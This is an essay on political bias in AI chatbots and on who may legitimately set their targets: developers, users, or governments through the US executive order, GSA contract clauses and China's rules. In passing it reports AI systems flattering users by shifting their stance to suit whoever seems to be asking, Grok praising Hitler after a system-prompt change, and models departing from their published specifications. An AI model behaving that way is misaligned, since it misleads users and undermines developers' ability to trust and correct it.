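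In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that developers should use principles produced by fair processes to decide how AI behaves. They reject the common views that AI should do what people intend, or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both views give too little guidance when a system affects parties with different interests, and too little weight to the need to justify its behaviour to everyone it affects. If a landlord uses a chatbot to choose between applicants, for example, the rules should be justifiable to the applicants as well as the landlord.

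Lazar draws on Waldron's account of the rule of law for contestability and limits. Those who govern should treat like cases alike, explain their decisions, let people challenge them, and risk dismissal for persistent misconduct. Lazar doesn't require every use of AI to meet such demanding standards. The need for them grows as the effects get larger, as they touch more of people's lives, and as one decision-maker can influence more people. A hobbyist with 200 users needs far less justification than a company whose chatbot half a country relies on.

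These criteria also rest on value judgements. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that any democratic procedure assumes certain values, such as the equality of voters, and someone could reasonably ask what justifies them. A procedure for choosing that procedure would face the same question. They also worry that people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too vague to guide a model. Both problems are real, but a company that publishes its target and corrects mistakes still has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the silent company, even if neither can prove its claim to everyone.

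### Ownership, knowledge and responsibility

Developers can make a good case for choosing the targets themselves. They build and own the models, and owners can usually decide what to offer others. A vegan supermarket, for example, doesn't have to sell meat. A newspaper may campaign for lower taxes, and a company could similarly regard its chatbot's answers as editorial work. Whether the law protects those choices is a separate matter from whether the company has a moral right to make them.

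The comparison with a newspaper works best when readers know whose opinions they are getting, and it weakens the more the AI company hides its influence. Most people who buy a campaigning newspaper can recognise its editorials as the paper's own views, but a chatbot's answer often looks like a summary of what is known, written for the person who asked.

Ownership also becomes a weaker claim to authority as people come to depend on the thing owned. Lazar argues that the more important an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people. A company could therefore be free to publish a partisan chatbot for its fans, but it could need more than ownership to justify choosing the political rules for a chatbot that most schools and workplaces use.

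Developers also know more than anyone else about how their models work. They can predict that a certain instruction will make a model refuse harmless questions, or that training on certain examples will make it flatter people. Anyone who set a target without that knowledge might choose one that no model could reach. But engineers who know how to reach a target may know no more than a nurse or a farmer about whether a chatbot should recommend policies. Their technical knowledge gives developers a strong claim to advise on the decision and carry it out, but not to make it.

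A company could try to justify its choice without claiming to know the right answer. Steingrüber and Baum discuss a rule known as maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weighs each moral view by the probability that it is correct. Suppose a company gives a 60% probability to the view that its chatbot should recommend policies when the evidence supports them, and 40% to the view that it should leave political decisions to users. On the first view, recommending is worth 10 points and explaining both sides is worth 6. On the second, recommending is worth nothing and explaining both sides is worth 8. The expected scores are:

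recommending: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

explaining both sides: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8

The company would therefore have its chatbot explain both sides. But if the company gave the first view a 75% probability, the scores would be 7.5 and 6.5, and it would have the chatbot make recommendations instead. The rule forces the company to state its assumptions, which helps critics, but it doesn't justify giving the company's probabilities more weight than anyone else's.

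Developers' responsibility for harm is another argument for letting them decide what a model says. If a chatbot helps someone make a weapon or encourages a suicidal teenager, people rightly blame the company, and it would be unfair to hold a company responsible for answers it had no power to prevent. That justifies giving developers a veto over dangerous answers, but it has little bearing on how their chatbots discuss tax policy.

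### Whether users can leave

Competition may be developers' best argument for choosing their models' values themselves. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its developer objects to it. A customer who can easily use another assistant, or go to the shop, is no more coerced than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. The customer would be coerced if that assistant became the standard way to shop and was very difficult to avoid. So as long as people can choose among chatbots with different values, developers might not need democratic approval for theirs.

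Users might also seem to agree to a company's rules by continuing to use its product. Philosophers have long debated whether people consent to a government by staying in the country. David Hume compared such people to someone carried aboard a ship against their will, who obeys the captain only to avoid having to jump into a stormy sea. Leaving a chatbot is much easier than leaving a country, so the argument from consent is stronger for OpenAI than for most governments.

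The argument that people consent to a chatbot's rules by using it still has gaps. The philosopher A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only when everyone understands that it does, people know how and when to object, and objecting is neither difficult nor too harmful to them. Few people who ask a chatbot for a recipe think they are approving its rules for discussing abortion. Employees and pupils whose firm or school has chosen one chatbot can't easily use another there.

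Switching chatbots also helps only if the alternatives differ and users can see how they differ. A few companies make the most widely used chatbots, and the models in Barmettler's Swiss test all leaned centre-left, so a conservative who switched from one to another might get much the same answers. If developers keep their defaults hidden, users can't compare them before choosing, and may never notice a slant that shows mainly in what an answer leaves out.

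Competition can reduce the need to justify a debiasing target to users, who can switch to another model, but it does much less for people affected by a model they don't use. A rejected job applicant, for example, has no contract with the company whose model ranked the applications. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a combination of expert judgement and public input may work best in at least some settings, along with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems that all share the same values.

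### Published specifications

A developer can publish a model specification instead of staying silent about how its models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are the best-known examples. OpenAI writes that it wants people outside the company to be able to inspect and debate how its models should behave. It has changed the Model Spec many times in response to public feedback, including feedback from formal consultations.

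Specific examples make it easier to challenge a model's behaviour. In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification. A user who got a lecture instead could point to this example to show that the model had failed by OpenAI's own standard, not just that they disliked the answer.

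Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, gives a similar reason for publishing Claude's constitution, which he helped to write. Publication lets the public tell which behaviours Anthropic intended and which are mistakes, and helps users make a more informed choice between AI systems. But he sees the document as more like a guide to raising the model than a law for it to obey. That may help the model in situations nobody foresaw, but it probably makes it harder for a critic to prove that an answer broke a rule.

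A published specification is useful only if the model follows it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts, each aimed at one of 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The results show that OpenAI's models sometimes depart from its published rules even in ordinary conversations. They don't measure how many real answers comply, because the prompts were simple and Guo and Wolfe didn't weight them by importance or by how often such requests occur.

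Even when a model follows the rules, the rules leave much to interpretation. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who label training examples to judges, because they must apply abstract principles that conflict. It argues that current methods give labellers too much unexamined freedom, and warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false impression of ethical compliance. For example, a company might publish principles of honesty and kindness while its labellers quietly decide which comes first when they conflict.

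OpenAI compares its system to a written constitution and the case law that interprets it. In a constitutional democracy, though, different bodies usually write the laws and decide cases, and citizens can vote out the legislators. OpenAI writes the Model Spec, interprets it, trains the models and, in these tests, used its own model to grade the results. Outsiders can criticise each step but can't overrule the company.

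A company's published constitution may also cover only some of its models. Carlsmith says that a constitution should ideally apply to internal and research models too, but that Claude's covers only Anthropic's main production models. A political slant in an internal model might matter little to the public unless staff used that model to write training examples for the next version of Claude.

Commercial and political pressure can affect a published document too. One of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which depends partly on keeping governments and the public content. OpenAI also promises to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the product that doesn't benefit them. Publishing these aims gives critics something to hold the company to. OpenAI can still change them, but people could then compare the old and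 new versions.

Anthropic has acknowledged the "outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values", in a passage that Schuster and Kilov quote. Schuster and Kilov think that neither human ratings nor a written constitution makes a model's decisions democratically legitimate. Raters, for example, don't know what policy the model will learn from their choices, so they aren't voting for one. The argument is strongest for systems that allocate jobs or organs. A chatbot that explains both sides of a dispute makes fewer decisions for people, so a published and correctable policy may be enough, even if no one has voted on it.

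### xAI's changes to Grok

OpenAI and Anthropic at least published general rules for their models, whereas xAI repeatedly changed Grok's instructions in 2025 without first agreeing on such rules with the public. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

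The passage about "white genocide" followed in May. xAI described that change as unauthorised too. The company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review.

In early July, after Musk complained about Grok's answers, xAI added an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler in public posts. xAI deleted the line and apologised. It blamed outdated instructions in the software around the model, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

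According to xAI, the employees who made the February and May changes had no right to do so. Better internal controls might have stopped both. The July instruction is harder to dismiss as unauthorized, because it was part of a shift to the right that the company wanted. Requiring managers to approve every edit offers no protection when the slant comes from the managers or from an owner they want to please.

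Publishing the prompts helped, because outsiders could read the July instruction and question it within days. Users had learned of the February instruction only because Grok's output revealed it. But xAI had not published a settled target people could use to judge whether an edit was a correction or a new slant. "Truth-seeking", the company's usual description of Grok, doesn't determine how much emphasis to give each side of a dispute about taxes.

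xAI also reversed its worst changes only after the public had seen the results. Critics could embarrass the company, but no independent body could review an edit beforehand or order xAI to undo it. The same is true of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their advantage is that a secret edit of this kind would more clearly break a promise. OpenAI's promise about objectivity in ChatGPT, for example, would make a hidden instruction to protect its chief executive a plain breach.

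### Meta's statement that models lean left

Companies can also announce a political correction. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics". It wanted Llama to understand and explain both sides of a contentious issue. According to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025), Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

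Critics objected to Meta's motives and to its goal. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the announcement "a pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI thought that refusals were an important part of a usable model and didn't see why Meta would boast of having fewer. The LGBTQ+ organisation GLAAD said that some of Llama 4's answers referred to conversion therapy, a discredited practice that tries to change people's sexual orientation. GLAAD warned against treating junk science as equal to established research.

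Meta was broadly right that models leaned left, and most later audits found the same, but its claim that all leading models did was too strong. Axios cites research from 2023 in which an earlier version of Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested, and ChatGPT the most left-leaning. Refusing less often also doesn't make a model balanced. Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test of matched requests in late 2025.

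Hanna's objection doesn't show that the target was wrong, since a company might correct a real slant in order to please a government. But the motive matters to legitimacy, because a company that chooses a target to please one administration may drop it for the next. Users would then have had no say in either decision.

Meta did better on publicity than the silent company would, because its statement named the problem, the goal and one measure of progress. The statement revealed much less about how Meta had pursued the goal. Vaibhav Srivastav of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told Axios that the public knows little about what goes into this later training. Critics could dispute the goal of explaining both sides, but they couldn't find out which issues Meta had included or who had decided what the two sides were.

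### Letting each user choose

If developers lack the right to choose a political target for everyone, they could let each user choose one. A conservative could ask for conservative answers, a socialist could ask for socialist ones, and someone else could ask for both. This is steerable pluralism used as a solution to the problem of legitimacy, since nobody would need the right to choose for others.

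Respect for people's judgement is a strong reason to allow this. Adults decide which newspapers to read and which friends to ask for advice, and most would resent a company that decided for them. OpenAI gives a similar reason for having its models follow users' instructions within limits. It writes that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought were good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

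User choice can turn into flattery, however. A user who asks for a libertarian view of the minimum wage knows what kind of answer to expect, but someone who merely mentions owning a restaurant may get an answer that favours employers and take it for a balanced one. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models adapt to whoever seems to be asking, which suggests that this happens without the user choosing it.

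OpenAI's rules try to separate the two cases. The model may adapt its tone or style to how a user writes without being asked, but changing its factual stance requires an explicit instruction, which keeps the change visible. The distinction is sensible, though it depends on training that doesn't always work. It also protects only users who remember their instructions. Someone who chose a conservative perspective in March might have forgotten that the setting was still on when they asked about tariffs in November.

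Users could also become isolated in their own views. If a socialist's chatbot never gave the best case against rent control, the user might come to think that no good case existed. People already isolate themselves by reading only one newspaper, so the risk alone doesn't justify taking the choice away. But a chatbot answers far more kinds of question than a newspaper and can adapt its tone to each reader. A company could reduce the risk by labelling one-sided answers and offering the other side with one click, but forcing the other side into every answer would defeat the purpose of the choice.

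People other than the user also have a claim when a chatbot's answers affect them. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to rank applicants from the perspective of someone who thinks single mothers make bad tenants. The landlord freely chose that perspective, but the applicants didn't, and it may lose them a home. This is why Gabriel and Keeling think following a person's intentions can't be the whole standard for AI. The landlord's freedom to hear an opinion is a much better reason to let the chatbot explain the prejudice than to let it rank applicants on that basis.

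The harm is less direct when a user asks for partisan writing. A one-sided speech about immigration may offend some listeners, but speeches are a normal part of politics and opponents can answer them. A thousand messages from invented voters, by contrast, would deceive readers about how many people hold a view. A company can allow the speech and refuse the messages, whichever side the user supports.

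### The default and the limits

Someone still has to decide how a chatbot answers people who don't choose a political perspective. If 100 million people use the chatbot and 5% choose one, the default determines the answers that the other 95 million receive. A company could ask every new user to pick a perspective before the first conversation, but many would click any option just to get past the question.

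Someone also has to write the choices. A menu with "progressive", "moderate" and "conservative" leaves out libertarians and religious socialists. Conservatives disagree with one another about tariffs and foreign wars, so the staff who wrote the conservative setting would have to choose between their positions. Users could instead describe their own views, but the results would then depend on how well the model can express them. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found that most models rarely produced free-market liberal positions even in a role that called for them, so a user with those views would have less choice than a social democrat.

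Some limits have to apply whatever a user wants. OpenAI's hard rules mainly forbid help with catastrophic or physical harm and with breaking the law, and the company has extra safeguards for users under 18. People with very different politics could accept most of these rules, since they don't want strangers to get help building bombs. People disagree more about the reasons for limits on opinions, such as a rule on whether a user may ask for an essay defending a dictatorship.

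Businesses can narrow users' choice further. Their instructions to OpenAI's models outrank those of users, so an employer's chatbot could refuse to discuss trade unions even if a worker asked about them. The worker could use another chatbot at home, but might not know that the one at work had been told to avoid the subject. User choice would mean more if the employer had to disclose the restriction and the worker could ask the chatbot which subjects it had been told to avoid.

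## Governments as the judge of bias

A government could require employers to disclose restrictions like these. Governments already make rules for food labels, bank loans and television adverts. Voters can replace the people who make those rules, but they did not elect OpenAI or Anthropic. However, a government that decides which political answers count as biased also influences how chatbots describe its own record.

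### Elected officials with a stake in the answers

An elected government can justify its authority to judge bias better than a company can, because courts can overrule it and voters can remove it. Its rules can cover every company, so people don't have to compare chatbots to find a fair one. It can also protect people who have no power as customers. A rejected tenant can't replace the screening tool the landlord chose, but can complain to a public agency.

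The argument against letting governments judge bias is that those in power would gain control over the information citizens receive. Suppose a regulator has banned "partisan" answers, and prices rise sharply before an election. Officials appointed by the governing party would decide whether a chatbot may blame the party's tariffs for the increase. Voters could punish the party for abusing this power only if they found out about it, and many would be getting their news from the same chatbots. Reporters were unable to establish, for example, why the America.gov chatbot stopped discussing fraud in the 2020 election.

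Voters also control such rules only indirectly. The main American rules on political bias in AI came from a president's order and the officials carrying it out, not from a vote in Congress. A voter who disliked the rules would have to weigh them against taxes, wars and other issues at the next election.

### Buyer, regulator and enforcer

How much these arguments matter depends on what the government is doing:

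| Role | What the government does | What it affects | Main check on its power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Sets terms for the AI its agencies use | Public employees' work and public services | Suppliers can turn down the contract |
| Regulator of private speech | Tells companies what their chatbots may say to the public | Everyone's chatbot | Constitutional protection of speech |
| Enforcer of anti-discrimination law | Penalises decisions that wrongly disadvantage a protected group | Jobs, homes and loans | Courts, which examine evidence about particular decisions |

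Enforcing anti-discrimination law is the easiest role for governments to justify. Legislators have set the target, someone has lost a job or a home, both sides can present evidence, and the court doesn't have to decide whether anyone's political opinions are balanced. In hiring, US agencies have used a rule of thumb since 1978 that investigators should look more closely if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If a screening tool accepts 60 of every 100 men and 42 of every 100 women, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.7, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The employer can still defend the tool by showing that it tests something the job requires.

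Political priorities affect enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. The order did not repeal the underlying statutes, so rejected applicants could still bring some of these cases themselves.

The FTC's draft policy on accuracy would have the government regulate what chatbots tell the public. Most of the administration's other efforts against bias in AI have used the government's power as a buyer.

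### The executive order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, published in full as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

1. *Truth-seeking.* Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
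2. *Ideological neutrality.* Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, meaning efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination and treat them fairly. A company that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system.

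Trump defended the order by saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports. The order itself argues in more measured terms that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its examples include an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for people of other races.

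The general aim is reasonable, because an agency that uses a model to summarise history or draft letters needs accurate answers, and taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for a hidden slant. The order also leaves developers some freedom. It bans only judgements that are built in intentionally, so it would not apply to a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training text. Companies may also meet the neutrality requirement by being open about ideological judgements, for example by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results.

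Critics objected to using purchases this way at all. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, said the order conflicted with good purchasing practice and the administration's own earlier directives, according to IAPP's *How the U.S. DOJ has revamped its AI procurement process*.

### Neutrality with one named dogma

The order requires neutrality between ideologies but names only DEI as a dogma. Its definition of DEI also combines very different things: suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating how often groups appear in a model's outputs, discriminating by race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

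Almost everyone would object to a model that suppressed facts, but the listed concepts are ideas that researchers study and dispute. Suppose an official asks a model why Black Americans have less wealth on average than white Americans. A good answer might discuss income, education, inheritance and past discrimination in housing. Some scholars use the term "systemic racism" for the lasting effects of such discrimination. Critics could accuse a model of incorporating the concept if it explained this view, or of hiding a serious position if it didn't. The order doesn't make clear which answer a company should prefer.

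The order names no right-wing counterpart to DEI. All its examples are excesses that conservatives had complained about, although Grok had publicly praised Hitler earlier the same month. A supporter could reply that DEI is only an example, and that most audits find a left-wing lean. Those findings would justify checking for left-wing slant, but they don't show that a whole set of ideas is dogma. The order could instead have named a fault that any side can commit, such as changing historical facts to suit a cause.

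If a future president replaced "DEI" in the order with "Christian nationalism", defined that to include the concept of religious liberty, and kept the rest, many supporters of the current order would object that the government should not decide which beliefs are dogmas. They would be right, and the same objection applies to the current order.

### The budget office turns neutrality into paperwork

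The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and purchasing, had to tell agencies how to apply the order. OMB director Vought (2025) repeated both principles in memo M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, but dropped the words "such as DEI". The memo mostly lists the documents agencies should request. It doesn't define neutrality any further or set a score that a model must reach.

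Every company selling a language model has to provide at least its rules for acceptable use, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that talks to the public, an agency can ask for more. It might request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, or the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. It can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, which would include Colorado's and the European Union's.

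Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. In May the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) stated that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A company that writes its own bias test can choose issues on which its model does well. An official test would make this harder, but it would give the administration more control over what counts as neutral. An independent body that published its questions could reduce both risks.

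### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, turned the principles into contract terms. It published two drafts before issuing a final clause at the end of September 2026.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually |
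| Example of a dogma | DEI | None | None |
| Intentional ideological judgements | Forbidden | Forbidden, with a list of methods | No explicit ban |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the president's order. It left out the exception for judgements that users request or can readily see. It would also have barred models from refusing requests because of a company's discretionary policies. For example, if a company had a rule against writing hundreds of letters from invented citizens, its model would still have had to write them for a federal agency that had a lawful reason to want them. The government would then have set the refusal policy as well as the standard of neutrality.

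The June draft dropped this rule and the reference to DEI. But it made the duty of neutrality stricter by requiring contractors to ensure compliance rather than just make an effort (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). It also barred contractors from introducing ideological judgements through methods including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts (Venable, 2026). Developers use the same methods to reduce political slant. A company that added conservative texts to its training data to balance a left-wing lean could therefore have been obeying the clause or breaking it, depending on whether officials thought the result was neutral.

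The final clause, which took effect on 19 October, mostly avoids this problem. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or analysis. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty. The clause caps a contractor's liability for removing a failed system at 25% of the value of the affected order.

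The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply to tools that contractors use only internally. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations, which let the agency act immediately. Formal rule-making will follow.

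The "unbiased AI principles" partly remain. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that agencies can still ask contractors for documents and testing methods related to them. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase from the March draft.

The word "unsolicited" makes some cases clearer. If an employee asks for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, its opinions are solicited. But if an employee asks only for the current rate, and the model adds that it has not risen since 2009, one official might consider that useful context and another might consider it a campaign message. The government can also test for any "other factors" it chooses. A company that didn't know how officials would judge such answers might make its model say as little as possible, or try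 to guess what the administration wanted to hear.

Reactions were mostly favourable but cautious. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts at George Washington University, who thought the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but didn't know what "ideological content" meant. She feared officials could use the phrase as a pretext for rejecting companies whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the clause was less open to political abuse than the drafts, although an administration could still interpret "objectivity" to suit its agenda.

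### What the industry objected to

Before GSA weakened the clause, companies had complained that they could not tell what it required. The Business Software Alliance's *Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), submitted for a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" were too unclear to turn into technical measures. The group also found the June draft contradictory because it required contractors to reduce bias but seemed to discourage the filters they might use to do so. It wanted the government to use widely available tests instead of its own undisclosed ones.

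Many contractors also don't control the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that firms can't guarantee the neutrality of a model they only integrate into their products. For example, a small company that sells a tax-help chatbot based on GPT can rewrite the system prompt but can't see or change the training data.

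*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes a related dispute over models from outside suppliers. Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the government, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of another company's model and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The chip maker Nvidia warned that the clause would shut out models that anyone can download, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government and couldn't accept its terms.

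These companies complained partly because they wanted lower costs and less liability, but the difficulty they described was real. GPT-5.5 did well on a test of matched political requests but mostly gave one-sided answers on another. A contractor offering that model could be complying or in breach, depending on which test an official chose.

### The Pentagon keeps the two principles

The day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued its own guidance. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, a senior official responsible for contracting policy, told purchasing staff that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory. The guidance includes three templates: a form for choosing how much information a supplier must provide, wording for requests for bids, and wording for contracts.

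Staff can adapt the templates to the context and risk of each purchase, which makes sense because software has very different uses. A tool that summarises cyberattacks needs accurate answers but may never discuss politics, as OMB's memo also recognised. But this flexibility gives individual officials more influence over what neutrality requires. A company could sell the same model to a civilian agency under a duty of "reasonable efforts" and to the Army under a contract that names both original principles.

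OMB's rules exempt national security systems, although the office encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems where practicable. The rules cover the Pentagon's other language models, such as those it buys for ordinary office work.

### Moody v. NetChoice and the balance of private speech

The US Constitution limits the government much more tightly when it regulates private speech than when it buys software. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Supporters thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued over both laws, and the Supreme Court decided the cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

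The Court returned the cases to lower courts, which had not considered the laws' full range of effects. But five justices explained why Texas probably couldn't apply its law to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. A platform that chooses and arranges posts according to its own standards is expressing itself, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. The state can't override those choices just because it wants a better mix of opinions. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) quotes the Court's statement that governments have no business deciding the right mix of private opinions or trying to "un-bias" speech they consider slanted. Three other justices regarded this part of the opinion as non-binding.

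Techdirt argues that *Moody* makes the FTC's draft policy on accuracy unconstitutional. The FTC could answer that the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so it could punish a broken promise of impartiality without deciding what balance of opinions is right. That defence is much weaker if the agency first has to decide whether an answer about tax policy was objective.

The Court has not decided how far this protection covers AI outputs. A developer who writes rules for discussing abortion, and trains a model to follow them, makes choices that look editorial. But Facebook's feed consists mostly of posts that people wrote, while a chatbot produces new text that may not have been read by anyone at the company. The majority in *Moody* left open whether the protection would apply if an algorithm responded only to users' behaviour and applied none of the company's own standards. Justice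 Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a platform makes a protected choice if it leaves an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful.

In May 2025, early in a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The case concerned a teenager who died by suicide after using Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. It didn't involve political balance, so it offers limited guidance about rules on slant.

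Under *Moody*, a developer would probably have its strongest claim to constitutional protection for rules it deliberately sets for political answers, and a weaker claim for a political lean that nobody intended. The executive order forbids developers to put ideological judgements into models intentionally, yet those judgements may be the ones the Constitution protects most strongly when the government is not the customer.

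### What changes when the government is the customer

A government that buys a chatbot for its own website is choosing how to speak, much as when it hires a speechwriter. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family planning services on condition that the funded programme did not counsel patients about abortion. By similar reasoning, an agency could buy a model that explains its policies without arguing against them. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse the contract and keep selling to everyone else.

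The government's power as a funder has limits. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money for HIV work must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It held that the government could control how the groups used its money but could not require them to adopt its views as their own.

An AI purchasing rule could raise a similar problem, because most companies train one model for all their customers. Suppose a separate federal version would cost a company $50 million to train, and federal contracts would earn it $30 million. The company could give up the contracts or change the model for everyone. If it changed the model, the purchasing rule would alter the answers the public gets, although no law required the change.

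A rule that applied only to the government's copy would mostly avoid this effect. For example, an agency could ask for a particular system prompt and leave the underlying model unchanged. GSA's March draft took this approach to refusals, since its ban did not require companies to retrain a model. The executive order is broader, because it concerns how a model was developed.

Even where the Constitution allows the government to choose a chatbot's answers, citizens may object to the answers it chooses. Someone who asks a public chatbot about benefits or elections may expect information from the state, not publicity for its leaders. The government could reduce the risk of such publicity by publishing the chatbot's instructions and recording changes to them, so that people could see when an answer changed and who ordered the change.

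### China's official values

In China the government openly sets a political target for privately run chatbots. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and democracy as the Communist Party understands it. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. They also require providers to prevent discrimination and improve accuracy, rules that would be familiar in Europe or America.

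A technical standard published in 2024 turned these aims into numbers, and a national standard followed in 2025. Under the 2024 version, companies need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the answers in a sample must pass. Companies also need two further sets of at least 500 questions each:

- Questions the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%.
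- Questions the model should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%.

The second set must cover subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political. The model has to discuss approved subjects in an acceptable way and refuse forbidden ones. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can test the model themselves.

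Audits suggest that these pressures affect what users see. In a 2026 paper, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models' answers to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of the questions, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They were still more restrictive than the foreign models in English, so censored Chinese training text is unlikely to be the only cause.

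In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives roughly four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of a rival government and chose which narratives to test, so its figure warrants more caution than the academic results. Bladon and Bent also found that later training moved three of four Chinese models towards China's side in disputes between countries. None of these audits separates the effect of the regulations from that of companies' own caution or preferences.

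The American purchasing rules are much less coercive than China's rules. Companies criticised GSA's drafts in public, the agency changed them, and a developer who rejects the final terms can still offer a chatbot to anyone other than the federal government. In China, a company that rejects the official target can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public. Users there can't choose a domestic competitor with different political rules, because the same requirements apply to every company.

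Once a Chinese company releases a model for download, however, developers elsewhere can change its answers. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions on about 300 subjects that Perplexity had identified as censored in China. Perplexity's staff thereby replaced the Chinese government's target for the model's answers with their own. They called the new version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

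## Asking the public

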